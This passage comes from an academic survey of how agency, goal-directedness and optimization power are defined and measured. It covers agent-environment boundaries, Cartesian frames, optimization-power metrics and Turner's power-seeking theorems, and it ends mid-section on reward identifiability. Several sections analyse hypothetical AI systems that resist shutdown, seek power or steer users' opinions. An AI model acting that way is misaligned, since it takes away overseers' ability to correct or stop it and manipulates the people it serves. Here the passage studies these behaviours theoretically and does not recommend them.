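Their main evidence about boundaries comes from Jiang's *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019). Suppose a program learns to play a video game. A pre-processing step shrinks the game's detailed screen image, and a neural network uses the smaller image to estimate the return from each action. The shrinking step can count as part of the agent or part of the environment. Many learning algorithms behave identically under either description, but some quantities that theorists use to analyze them change.

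In Jiang's smallest example, the program has only one action, and two equally common screens look the same after shrinking. The action earns 1 on the first screen and 0 on the second. If the shrinking happens inside the agent, the environment has two states, where the action is worth 1 and 0. If it happens in the environment, there is one state, where the action is worth 0.5 on average.

Suppose the network estimates 0.5 every time. The Bellman error measures how far an estimate is from the average reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. In this one-step task, the error is 0.5 in each state under the first description and zero under the second. A standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least −0.5 under the first description and at least 0.5 under the second, although the program earns 0.5 on average either way.

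The best policy can change too. In a simplified version of another of Jiang's examples, a player takes the high road or the low road, then opens a red or a blue box. After the high road, the prize is in the red box 90 percent of the time, and after the low road, 50 percent of the time. The full screen shows which box holds the prize, but the shrunken picture doesn't.

If the shrinking belongs to the environment, the best policy is to take the high road and open the red box, which wins 90 percent of the time. If it belongs to the agent, the best policy is to open whichever box holds the prize. That always wins, so it doesn't matter which road the player takes. A developer who trains the network to imitate this second policy may therefore teach it nothing about choosing a road, which is what it most needs help with.

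The average return of a fixed policy from the usual starting states doesn't depend on the boundary, because a researcher can measure it by running the program and adding up the rewards. The boundary affects only the standard of comparison, which is how well a player could do with either the small picture or the full screen. There is a correct answer in each case, but a developer who wants to know how much this network could improve needs the small-picture standard, because the network never receives the full screen.

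Jiang also considers an extreme boundary, where the state of the random number generator is shown on the screen. The best possible player would then know the result of every future dice roll, so it would be a poor standard for judging real players.

### Finding agents by experiment

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose finding agents by experiment. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would change that price if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

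Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time and otherwise on the left. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. An experimenter who didn't know that the mouse was an agent could find out as follows:

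1. Change how one part of the situation works, keep the rest fixed, and see whether the mouse's way of choosing changes. If the cheese is now on the left 90 percent of the time, the mouse switches to going left. It also switches if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually slides the wrong way.
2. Make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, and change the ice again. The mouse no longer reacts, so it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. It does react to changes in where the cheese is, and the cheese has no further effects in the model that could explain this, so the mouse values the cheese for its own sake.
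3. Remove all effects of the mouse's choice, and move the cheese again. If the mouse no longer reacts, its earlier changes were a way of influencing whether it got the cheese.

The procedure then labels the mouse's choice a decision and the cheese a utility. Kenton and colleagues prove that the resulting diagram is correct if agents respond optimally to every change and break ties consistently, and if the experimenter can make every change the procedure needs in a way that lets agents learn about it. These are strong assumptions. For example, a mouse that doesn't react may not have had enough trials to notice that the cheese has moved. The procedure also fails when two agents share a utility, because it treats a person and a robot with the same goal as one agent.

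Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on whether it includes the process that created it. If a heater began to cool the room, an existing thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent under this definition. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most policies learned by reinforcement learning, which stay fixed after training.

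They also acknowledge that their labels depend on which variables the model includes. If the experimenter leaves out the cheese, the procedure labels the mouse's position a utility, as if the mouse just liked being on the right. If she leaves out the mouse's choice instead, the procedure labels the position a decision.

Some systems have more than one accurate description. In an actor-critic system, a "critic" predicts the reward from each action and an "actor" uses those predictions to choose actions. A detailed model contains two agents, one that aims for accurate predictions and one that aims for the highest predicted reward. A coarser model contains a single agent that aims for reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both models but reject a diagram in which the critic is the only agent, because it implies that the system isn't trying to influence the reward.

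This kind of mistake can affect safety. Earlier researchers proposed a recommender system that maximizes the clicks predicted by a model of the user. According to their diagram, the system had no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually fit such a model to past clicks. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the fitted model would change, and so would the recommender's policy. By their definition, this is evidence that the system influences people in a goal-directed way.

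### Is the choice of frame arbitrary?

These results show that judgments of agency depend on prior choices, but not that those choices are arbitrary. A person and a person with a stick are different systems, and a difference in their individuality no more makes individuality arbitrary than a difference in their weight makes weight arbitrary. Abel and colleagues anticipate that individuality may seem different from the other conditions, and reply that their argument doesn't rest on it alone.

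We can test one choice of variables against another when identifying the source of action. A model with only the mouse's choice and position correctly predicts that the mouse will react to the ice, but not that the mouse will go left after someone moves the cheese. The model that includes the cheese predicts both, so it is better for anyone who may want to move the cheese.

Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote that every system is adaptive with respect to something. This suggests that "adaptive" is an incomplete description, like "taller". A thermostat responds to a cold room, but it doesn't respond when the heater starts to cool. People can agree on both facts and still disagree about whether to call the thermostat adaptive.

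Their argument is strongest for goals. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behavior alone doesn't rule out any reward function. Abel and colleagues add that even a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. One way to exclude such goals, based on Dennett's intentional stance, is to attribute a goal only when it helps predict or explain what the system does. The rock's supposed goal fails this test because physics predicts the rock's path just as well without it.

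Abel and colleagues suggest that researchers might choose frames by their predictive or explanatory power. But if one frame can predict or explain better than another, the choice isn't arbitrary in the ordinary sense. They may mean only that nothing in the system forces the choice, which is a weaker and more plausible claim.

### When do two frames describe the same agent?

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) gives a precise rule for when two descriptions of an agent are equivalent. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of the agent's options, a set of the environment's possible states, and a function that gives the world resulting from each combination. We can write it as a matrix with a row for each option and a column for each state. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes the split between agent and environment as a way of dividing up the world, not a basic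 feature of it.

Suppose an agent in a corridor wants to reach the library, and the worlds record only which room it enters.

| | Library on left, raining | Library on left, dry | Library on right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left door | Library | Library | Kitchen |
| Left door while whistling | Library | Library | Kitchen |
| Right door | Kitchen | Kitchen | Library |

The first two rows are the same, and so are the first two columns. If we merge the duplicates, we get a smaller matrix:

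| | Library on left | Library on right |
|---|---|---|
| Left door | Library | Kitchen |
| Right door | Kitchen | Library |

Two frames are equivalent if they have the same matrix after we merge duplicate rows and columns and ignore their names. Whistling is therefore surplus here, but only because the worlds don't record it. If the worlds distinguished a silent trip to the library from a noisy one, the first two rows would differ. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, an agent may get an apple, an orange or chocolate. If the worlds record only how much the agent enjoys the snack, and it enjoys both fruits equally, then states that differ only in which fruit is available become duplicates.

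Moving the boundary generally produces a frame that isn't equivalent to the original. Suppose a person and a robot each have a switch, and a lamp lights up if either switch is on. If the robot is the agent and the person is part of its environment, the matrix is:

| | Person's switch off | Person's switch on |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's switch off | Dark | Light |
| Robot's switch on | Light | Light |

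If the person and the robot together are the agent, they have four options and the environment has only one state. Three of the options give light, so they merge into one row, and the option that gives darkness is the other row. The person and the robot together can guarantee darkness, but the robot alone can't.

Garrabrant and colleagues define an operation called externalizing, which moves some of an agent's choices into its environment. If we start with the pair's original four options, externalize the person's switch, and then merge duplicates, we get the robot's matrix. But if we merge the pair's options first, only "dark" and "light" remain, and we can no longer tell who turned on the lamp. So detail that is redundant under one boundary may be needed to move to another.

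The framework describes what an agent can control, but it doesn't test whether something is an agent. One could treat the weather as the agent by putting its "options" in the rows and the farmer's in the columns. Describing an agent as maximizing expected utility would require adding probabilities, which Garrabrant and colleagues leave to future work.

### Markov blankets

Some researchers have used statistics to look for the boundary. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. Someone who knows the blanket's values can't predict the inside any better by also learning about the outside. If the outside world affects a robot's program only through its camera, and the program affects the outside only through its wheels, the camera and the wheels form a blanket.

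Markov blankets are central to the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that things that persist behave as if they were making inferences about their surroundings. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2020) distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are tools for statistical inference, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries. They argue that people confuse the two, and that only strong theoretical assumptions can justify treating the blankets as real boundaries.

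Defenders of the theory disagree. Ramstead (2021) criticizes the distinction in *The empire strikes back*. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) argues that one can apply the theory without mistaking a feature of the model for a feature of the world, though the mistake is possible.

Even if the defenders are right, having a blanket may not distinguish an agent from a candle flame. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) defends the theory's wide scope by arguing that, as the number of variables grows, essentially all systems have a weakened form of blanket that lets some influence through.

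### Relative quantities and artifacts

A quantity can be relative to a frame without being an artifact. Someone walking forward through a train may move at 1 metre per second relative to the train and 21 metres per second relative to the platform. Both speeds are real relations between bodies, and adding the train's velocity to the first gives the second.

Even the ratio of 2 between the Celsius readings at noon and dawn can describe something real, because the temperature at noon was twice as far above the freezing point of water. The ratio is an artifact only when someone interprets it without reference to that freezing point.

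A claim about agency could likewise be relative and still factual, if we can say what it is relative to and give a rule for how it changes between frames. We have parts of such a rule. The externalizing operation specifies how an agent's options change when some of its choices move into the environment. Kenton and colleagues specify which variables take over the labels "utility" and "decision" when the original ones are missing, although they leave a general method for removing variables to future work. The average return of a fixed policy is the same wherever the boundary is drawn.

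No comparable rule converts conclusions reached under one standard of goal pursuit into conclusions under another. For example, one researcher may attribute goals to a system only when doing so improves predictions, while another may do so only when the system generates its own goals. In this respect, "agent" may be more like "weed" than like "velocity". Whether a plant is a weed depends on what the gardener wants to grow, even though other facts about the plant, such as where it grows and how fast it spreads, do not.

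Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of someone's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. This doesn't follow from frame-dependence alone. If a thermostat fails to adapt when its heater starts cooling the room, that failure is relative to that particular change, but it doesn't depend on who is watching. The objection is stronger if what counts as pursuing a goal depends on what an observer finds useful.

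Kagan and colleagues propose an alternative based on how a system processes information:

- Class I systems react to inputs and have no memory.
- Class II systems have memory but follow fixed rules.
- Class III systems change their own rules as a result of their past activity.

Kagan and colleagues argue that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are. But this classification also depends on how someone describes the system. They list on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although both kinds just switch a heater on and off. A learning program raises the same problem. If the numbers it adjusts during learning count as part of its rules, its rules change and it belongs in Class III. If they count as part of its memory, it follows one fixed rule for updating that memory and belongs in Class II.

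López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, focus on whether a system produces its own boundary and constraints. They object that if any system with a preferred state counts as an agent, we can't distinguish goals a system generates from goals outsiders impose on it. A thermostat's target temperature comes from its user, whereas a living cell continually rebuilds the structures that keep it alive, including its membrane.

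This makes the boundary of a cell largely a matter of fact, but it helps less with a robot that neither builds nor repairs its own casing. The best boundary for the robot depends on the question. The engineer who updates it every week should be inside the boundary if we want to know how the robot will behave next year, but not if we want to know whether it will cope if its wheels start turning backwards this afternoon.

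## Do measures of goal-directedness and optimization depend on how outcomes are described?

After deciding where an agent ends and its environment begins, a researcher still has to decide which events count as different outcomes. If a robot reaches the library once by day and once by night, she can count this as one outcome reached twice or as two different outcomes. This choice matters because if she draws enough distinctions, anything the robot does will count as pursuing a goal.

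### Every behavior maximizes something

A robot that only twitches can be described as maximizing expected utility. A history is the complete record of what the robot observes and does. If a utility function assigns 1 to every history in which the robot does exactly what its program makes it do, and 0 to every other history, the robot always gets 1, the highest possible value. A function like this can be built for any other program. A function that assigns 0 to every history also works, because every behavior maximizes it.

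The utility function has to assign utility to the whole history. If the robot instead got 1 for each correct twitch, it might get a higher total by skipping one twitch to stop somebody from switching it off.

This triviality undermines a popular argument about AI. Suppose an agent will pay a penny to swap an apple for a cherry, a penny to swap the cherry for a banana, and a penny to swap the banana for an apple. After all three trades, it has an apple again and three cents less. In coherence arguments, cases like this support the conclusion that a capable agent will act as if it maximizes expected utility. Some people also concluded that a capable AI will pursue goals in the world, perhaps by gathering resources or resisting shutdown.

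The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to that last step. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) reconstructs his argument from two premises: any behavior maximizes some utility function, and not all behavior is goal-directed. So maximizing a utility function doesn't show that a system has goals in the ordinary sense. Even the agent with the apple is not incoherent if the apple it ends up with counts as a different outcome from the apple it began with, since it may have wanted a history that included three trades.

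One can restore some content by restricting what utility may depend on. Suppose a robot moves back and forth between two rooms forever, although it could stay in either. If its reward depends only on which room it is in, this behavior is never better than settling in the better room, and it is as good only when the rooms have equal rewards. The claim that the robot maximizes a reward that distinguishes the rooms is therefore false, and anyone can check it. (Equal rewards still fit, so the researcher has to exclude indifference as well.)

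The restriction needs a justification, though. In *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, one participant rejects each of the obvious restrictions. Utility functions can't all be simple, because human values are complex. They can't all be about the present state of the world, because people would prevent past suffering if they could. And they needn't be comprehensible to humans, since an AI that extrapolated an octopus's values might end up with very alien ones.

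A better justification might come from how developers build AI systems. A developer who rewards a program only for the result it achieves gives it no reason to value going in circles. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) defends a connection between coherence and goals against Shah. The commenter who reconstructs Shah's argument calls it technically sound but also thinks it misses such a connection. Shah himself expects that people may well build goal-directed systems, but he bases this on facts about people and training that the theorem doesn't supply.

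### Counting outcomes

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure how strongly a process steers the world. He ranks the possible outcomes by preference, counts those at least as good as the one that happened, and divides by the total number. The optimization power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of this fraction's reciprocal. A robot that reaches the best of 1,024 rooms scores log₂(1,024/1) = 10 bits. The score uses preferences only through their ranking, so all utility functions that give the same ranking give the same score.

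The score depends heavily on how the researcher counts outcomes, even when the robot does the same thing. Suppose the best room is a library with 512 equally comfortable chairs, and the researcher lists sitting in each chair as a separate outcome. There are now 1,023 + 512 = 1,535 outcomes, of which 512 are tied for best, so the score falls to log₂(1,535/512), or about 1.6 bits. If she instead leaves the library whole and divides every other room into a front and a back, there are 2,047 outcomes and the score rises to about 11 bits.

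Yudkowsky allowed for this by saying that one needs a measure on the outcomes, and that counting is only the simplest kind. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. The score is −log₂ of the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the actual one. Splitting the library into chairs now leaves the score at 10 bits, because the chairs share the library's probability of 1 in 1,024.

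But the analyst has to choose the default. If the floor slopes so that a robot with its motors off would roll into the library half the time, the robot's getting there is worth 1 bit. One commenter on the post says that finding the right default is essentially the entire problem. In the commenter's example, getting a taco takes more optimization in a desert than in Berkeley, and a measure should explain why instead of assuming it. Another commenter worries that someone who knew everything about an agent would never be surprised by its success, so nothing would count as an optimizer. Yudkowsky's measure avoids that result because it depends on how surprising the outcome would be if there were no optimizer. But to work that out, the analyst has to imagine the same world without the agent, and so must already know what belongs to the agent.

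A ranking also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers a score based on the share of default expected utility, with utility measured from the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Adding an unreachable outcome can change this score. Suppose a cellar, a kitchen and a library have utilities of 0, 1 and 4 and equal default probabilities. The library accounts for 4/5 of the total, so reaching it scores 0.32 bits. Adding a dungeon with a utility of −100 that the agent has no chance of entering reduces the library's share to 104/305 and raises the score to 1.55 bits.

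The same post discusses John Wentworth's proposal to translate utilities into code lengths, so that maximizing expected utility amounts to minimizing the average number of bits needed to describe what happens. One unit of utility becomes one bit, so the number of bits depends on the arbitrary choice of utility unit. On the scale above, the library is 3 bits better than the kitchen, but doubling the utilities makes it 6 bits better without changing the preferences.

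### Choosing a programming language

Instead of scoring an agent on one task, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed to average over all the environments that a computer could simulate. They define the intelligence of a policy π as

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) V(π, ν),

where the sum runs over environments ν. V(π, ν) is the policy's expected discounted reward in that environment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and w(ν) is the environment's weight. A standard choice of weight is 2 to the power −K(ν), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program then counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

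Program length depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Choosing one is roughly like choosing a programming language. The choice matters fairly little for data compression, because a fixed-length translator lets one machine run another's programs, so the lengths of their shortest programs differ by at most a constant. A similar bound applies to the number of mistakes made in predicting a sequence.

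Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that an agent's intelligence score can depend almost entirely on the choice of universal machine. For any agent, there is an environment where the agent's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and every other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. Some universal machine gives this environment 99.9 percent of the weight. On that machine the agent scores at most 0.001, while any agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.999. They also prove that for every computable policy, even one that does nothing, some machine puts its score arbitrarily close to the highest possible.

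The results apply even to AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which maximizes expected reward over all computable environments using the same kind of weights. Leike and Hutter build a "dogmatic prior" around an arbitrary policy. It gives nearly all the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after any departure. AIXI follows the policy as long as it expects to earn more than some small amount ε by doing so, and therefore never learns that the punishment would not have happened. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) therefore concludes that AIXI can have no invariance theorem like the one for compression.

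Excluding the bad machines as unnatural would help. Hibbard (2008) had already argued that the measure is biased without some constraint on the machine. Requiring short translators to and from an ordinary machine would not exclude every bad machine. A dogmatic machine with ε = 1/1,000 needs only 10 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs, and the translator in the other direction is also short if the policy is simple, as doing nothing is. The requirement also doesn't specify which machine counts as ordinary. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the stable distribution he was looking for doesn't exist.

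Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about planners and rewards also depends on the language being reasonable, but this requires only that a few operations have short descriptions. An intelligence score needs a much stronger assumption, because the machine determines the weight of every environment.

### Counting goals

Some arguments about AI risk count goals instead of outcomes. The AI researcher Alex Turner and colleagues proved that, in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to seek power, which roughly means keeping many options open. "Most" here refers to the permuted versions of any given reward function, which are all the ways to reassign the same rewards among the states. If one choice leads to a set of final states that contains a copy of what the other choice offers, then at least half of the permuted versions favor the larger set, provided the agent cares enough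 about the distant future.

Suppose a robot can stay on or switch itself off, and then presses one of two buttons. If it is on, one button takes it to the library and the other to the kitchen. If it is off, the buttons do nothing. Suppose also that every outcome has a different utility. Across all permutations of these utilities among the outcomes, the share in which the best outcome requires staying on is the number of outcomes with the robot on divided by the total number of outcomes.

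| What counts as a different outcome | Outcomes with the robot on | Outcomes with the robot off | Share of permutations that favor staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it ends up | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Where it ends up and which button it pressed | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Only whether it is on | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Where it ends up, if it can first choose one of eight places to switch off | 2 | 8 | 1/5 |

Turner drew the same contrast in general terms. The tendency to seek power is strong for utility functions over sequences of observations and more moderate for rewards over states. It disappears for utility functions over sequences of actions and observations, the class under which every behavior counts as maximization.

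Turner also raised the main objection to his own theorems. They assume that permuting a plausible goal always gives another plausible goal, which is false for real goals. Developers reward a program for things they can observe, such as eating dots in Pac-Man or scoring a touchdown in a football game. If we shuffle the rewards among all the states of the game, nearly every result is so complicated that no developer would write it down.

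He therefore asked what happens when the reward depends only on certain features. Suppose a program playing StarCraft gets a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. It learns to gather any resource with a positive weight, and if all the weights are negative, it learns to throw everything away. Whether most plausible rewards lead to hoarding depends on which weights developers would choose. The theorem still holds only if plausible goals that favor the small set of options stay plausible after the swaps that make them favor the large one. Turner later added a separate criticism, that the reward function used in training needn't specify the trained system's goal.

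Giving equal weight to every permutation is thus a choice of measure, like giving equal weight to every outcome when counting bits. In both cases, choosing a better measure requires facts that the count leaves out, namely where the robot on the sloping floor would roll with its motors off, and which goals training tends to produce in AI systems.

### Agents and devices

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that a surprising result can be evidence against an optimizer. If we know that any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit outcome is evidence that there isn't one, even though the outcome has less than a one in a thousand chance of happening by accident. Whether a result is evidence for an optimizer depends on how likely it would be with one and without one.

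*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes the method in *Agents and Devices* (Laurent Orseau and colleagues, 2018) as using Bayes' rule to infer the probability that a system is a goal-directed agent rather than "just a device". The method gives simpler utility functions a higher prior probability and assumes that an agent usually takes the best action but sometimes acts at random.

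In a simplified example, a robot makes ten moves, each in one of four directions, and all ten are both north and the best move towards the library. Suppose an agent chooses at random a fifth of the time, so it makes the best move with probability 0.8 + 0.2/4 = 0.85. The probability that it makes all ten moves is 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.2, compared with about one in a million for a device that moves at random. If it takes 10 bits to describe the goal, the agent's prior is 1/1,024, and the agent is still about 200 times as probable as the random device. But a device that always moves north would make these ten moves with certainty. If its description takes 5 bits, it is about 160 times as probable as the agent. A researcher could then put up walls, and if the robot went around them, the result could reverse.

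The analyst chooses which devices to consider, the agent's error rate, the initial odds between agents and devices, and the language that sets the priors. Multiplying the utilities by a positive constant doesn't change which action is best, so it doesn't change the agent's predicted behavior. It could slightly change the length of the utility function's description.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

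MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given goal. For each level of success that is possible, they take the most random policy with that level of success. They find which of these policies best predicts the system, and compare it with guessing at random. For a single decision among n actions, their measure is

MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(action)] − log(1/n),

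where π_β is the Boltzmann policy with reliability β, and the average is over what the system really does.

Suppose a mouse can go towards the cheese or away from it, with utilities of 1 and −1, and goes towards it 80 percent of the time. The policy that fits best has β = log 2 and also goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. Its average log-probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing at random, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69 nats, which is exactly 1 bit.

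Because the analyst fits β, doubling the utilities halves the best β and leaves the score unchanged. Without this step, a mouse would seem more goal-directed toward twice the cheese utility than toward the cheese utility itself. The score also stays the same when the utilities are multiplied by a negative number, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores a full bit for the cheese utility. MacDermott and colleagues intend this, because reliable avoidance is no more likely to be an accident than reliable pursuit, but they note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

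The score does depend on how the analyst divides up the actions. If there is one way to approach the cheese and three ways to go away from it, the perfect mouse scores 2 bits instead of 1. If there are three equally good ways to approach and one way to go away, it scores log₂(4/3), or about 0.4 bits. For a perfect agent with one choice to make, the measure is the same as Yudkowsky's score, with actions counted in place of outcomes.

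When the goal is unknown, the analyst picks some variables and searches for the utility function over them that gives the highest score. If the variables include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, which is the same problem as with the twitching robot. MacDermott and colleagues remark that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text would tell us little. If the analyst leaves out variables that matter to the system's goal, the score can be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues recommend reading the score as the amount of evidence for goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, so a low score doesn't show that a system has no goals.

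They tested the measure in a small simulated world where an agent has to reach a goal without being blown off course into a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, the best policy's score for the official reward fell because accidental success became easier. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high. The agent headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behavior better than the official reward did.

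The score can also depend on the situations in which one observes a system. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first action and so spend their time in different places.

### Can anyone measure goals objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can. Part of their case rests on odd examples, such as a maze with no cheese, where wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other. The same holds if a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes. These examples are less damaging than they look, because the formula gives every policy a score of zero in both, which is the right score when a situation provides no evidence either way. The score is zero because all policies do equally well and the most random one amounts to guessing.

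Their objection about granularity is stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any piece, or relief from hunger, and it may or may not be satisfied with cream cheese. We can always make a goal more specific by adding another condition. The experiment with the enlarged goal shows that this happens in practice. They also argue that the single-agent model leaves out mutual influence. When two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on how the other reasons, and the calculation soon becomes intractable.

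Researchers have tried to improve on these measures. In 2025 Everitt and colleagues published a method for language models that, as Rajcic and Søgaard describe it, separates unwillingness from inability. It estimates a model's capabilities in controlled tests, calculates the best a system with those capabilities could do on a task, and compares this with what the model does. The comparison shouldn't penalize a model just for lacking capability, but the analyst still chooses the task, the tests and what counts as success. In 2024 Xu and Rivera instead trained classifiers to recognize goal-directedness from activity inside a network.

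Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this second approach can work. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they infer that networks don't encode goals directly. One negative result is weak evidence for that conclusion. Running such a network on a few examples would show which task it had learned, so its weights must contain the information. Raw weights also have redundancy of their own, since reordering the units in a hidden layer doesn't change what the network computes.

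### Real patterns

Daniel Dennett's essay *Real Patterns* (1991) offers a reply to the claim that goals exist only in an observer's interpretation. Dennett calls a pattern in some data real if some description of the data is shorter than listing it piece by piece, whether or not anyone has found that description. His main example is the Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. Some groups of cells, called gliders, keep their shape as they travel diagonally. Someone who tracks gliders can predict the grid with far less computation than someone who updates every cell.

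The twitching robot's utility function fails this test. To write down a function that assigns 1 to exactly what the robot does, we have to write down the robot's program, so mentioning utility doesn't shorten the description. Yudkowsky's post applies much the same test. It requires that stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is shorten the description of what happens, and that no description without a mind be equally short. For example, "the coin always lands heads" is already a short description, and adding that the coin wants to land heads only makes it longer.

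Suppose a delivery robot makes 100 trips through a building where people keep moving the furniture. Each trip takes 20 moves in one of four directions, so listing the moves takes 40 bits per trip, or 4,000 bits for all the trips. If the robot always takes the shortest route to the library, and we already know where the furniture was, a 50-bit description of its goal and skill may replace the whole list. Writing that description in a different programming language adds at most the length of a translator. If the translator is 500 bits long, the description takes at most 550 bits, which is still much shorter than the list. But after ten trips the list is only 400 bits long, so the choice of language could determine whether the description is shorter.

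A claim that an agent's goal compresses its behavior is about an existing record of that behavior. As the record grows, the choice of description language matters less, and people who prefer different languages will eventually agree about the claim. This is not true of the Legg–Hutter measure, which gives weight to environments the agent will never meet. No amount of data about the agent changes those weights.

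Compression doesn't fully remove the dependence on description, because the record has to be in some vocabulary before anyone can compress it. A list of the voltages in the robot's motors might favor a different description from a list of its moves. "Maximizes this reward" and "minimizes the opposite reward" are also almost equally short, so compression barely distinguishes them. Dennett accepted that two observers could find different patterns in the same data, one simpler and the other more accurate, with no further fact about which is correct.

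Rajcic and Søgaard take this pluralism to mean that a measurement reveals only the relation between a system and a modeling framework. But a relation can be an objective fact. The number of bits a given description saves on a given record is the same whoever measures it. Pluralism does mean that no single description is guaranteed to compress the behavior best. "The mouse seeks cheese" and "the mouse seeks something yellow" will compress the mouse's behavior equally well as long as all the cheese it meets is yellow and nothing else it meets is.

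## What evidence can separate two goals that fit the same behaviour?

A mouse that seeks cheese and one that seeks anything yellow may behave alike when all the cheese is yellow, but differently when it is white. Two goals that fit the same record of behavior can lead to very different actions after such a change, and the record may not limit how different those actions are.

### Why a good fit may not transfer

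Suppose a robot in a corridor can wait there for a reward of 0.5, or take a lift that is equally likely to open at the library or the kitchen. A mechanic then repairs the lift so that it opens at the library 90 percent of the time.

| Reward for library | Reward for kitchen | Expected reward of old lift | Expected reward of repaired lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −98 | 100 | 1 | −78.2 |

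Before the repair, the robot takes the lift under all three reward functions. Even a robot that sometimes makes mistakes would make them equally often under each. After the repair, the third reward function makes waiting far better than taking the lift.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen wherever the probabilities of an action's outcomes change. If the rewards for the library and the kitchen are 1 + x and 1 − x, the old lift is always worth 1, while the repaired lift is worth 1 + 0.8x, which can be any number. A much smaller repair, which raises the library's chance to 51 percent, makes the lift worth 1 + 0.02x, which can also be any number, though it takes a larger x. The theorem covers all evidence that can be calculated from the expected returns of the robot's actions, including its complete policy. So a developer who infers a reward function in a simulator has no guarantee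 about which actions will have the highest expected return under it in a real building with slightly different probabilities.

The theorem applies only if rewards can depend on where an action leads. It also describes the worst case. A developer could avoid rewards like −98 and 100 by preferring small numbers, but that preference also favors rewards of 1 and 1 over 2 and 0, so she might conclude that a robot that likes only the library doesn't care which room it reaches.

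Unknown beliefs cause a similar failure even when the goal is known. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It has learned their exact success rates, which are 40 percent for the first and 60 percent for the second. Two fifths of the patients have healthy blood pressure. The hospital then starts giving every patient another drug that makes their blood pressure healthy.

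Under one internal model that fits everything the AI has seen, the first treatment will now work for 20 percent of patients and the second for 80 percent. Under another, the first will work for 80 percent and the second for 40 percent. The models disagree about the 60 percent of patients whose blood pressure used to be unhealthy, because nobody has seen how they respond when it is healthy. An observer who knows only the AI's past behavior can't tell which treatment it will choose.

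Bellot and colleagues work out exactly when behavior does rule out a choice. Suppose instead that 80 percent of patients already had healthy blood pressure, and that the second treatment worked for all of them and the first for half. With the new drug, the second treatment must work for at least 80 percent of all patients. The first can work for at most 60 percent, which is the 40 percent it already helped plus the 20 percent nobody has seen with healthy blood pressure. The AI will therefore choose the second treatment, whatever its internal model. This assumes that the AI maximizes expected utility and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the original hospital.

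### Letting an experimenter choose the environment

Serving white cheese and repairing a lift both change the environment. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) ask how much an experimenter could learn if she could make any such change. In their setting, each state has its own reward, the agent always acts optimally, and the experimenter sees its whole policy. She decides where every action leads and with what probability.

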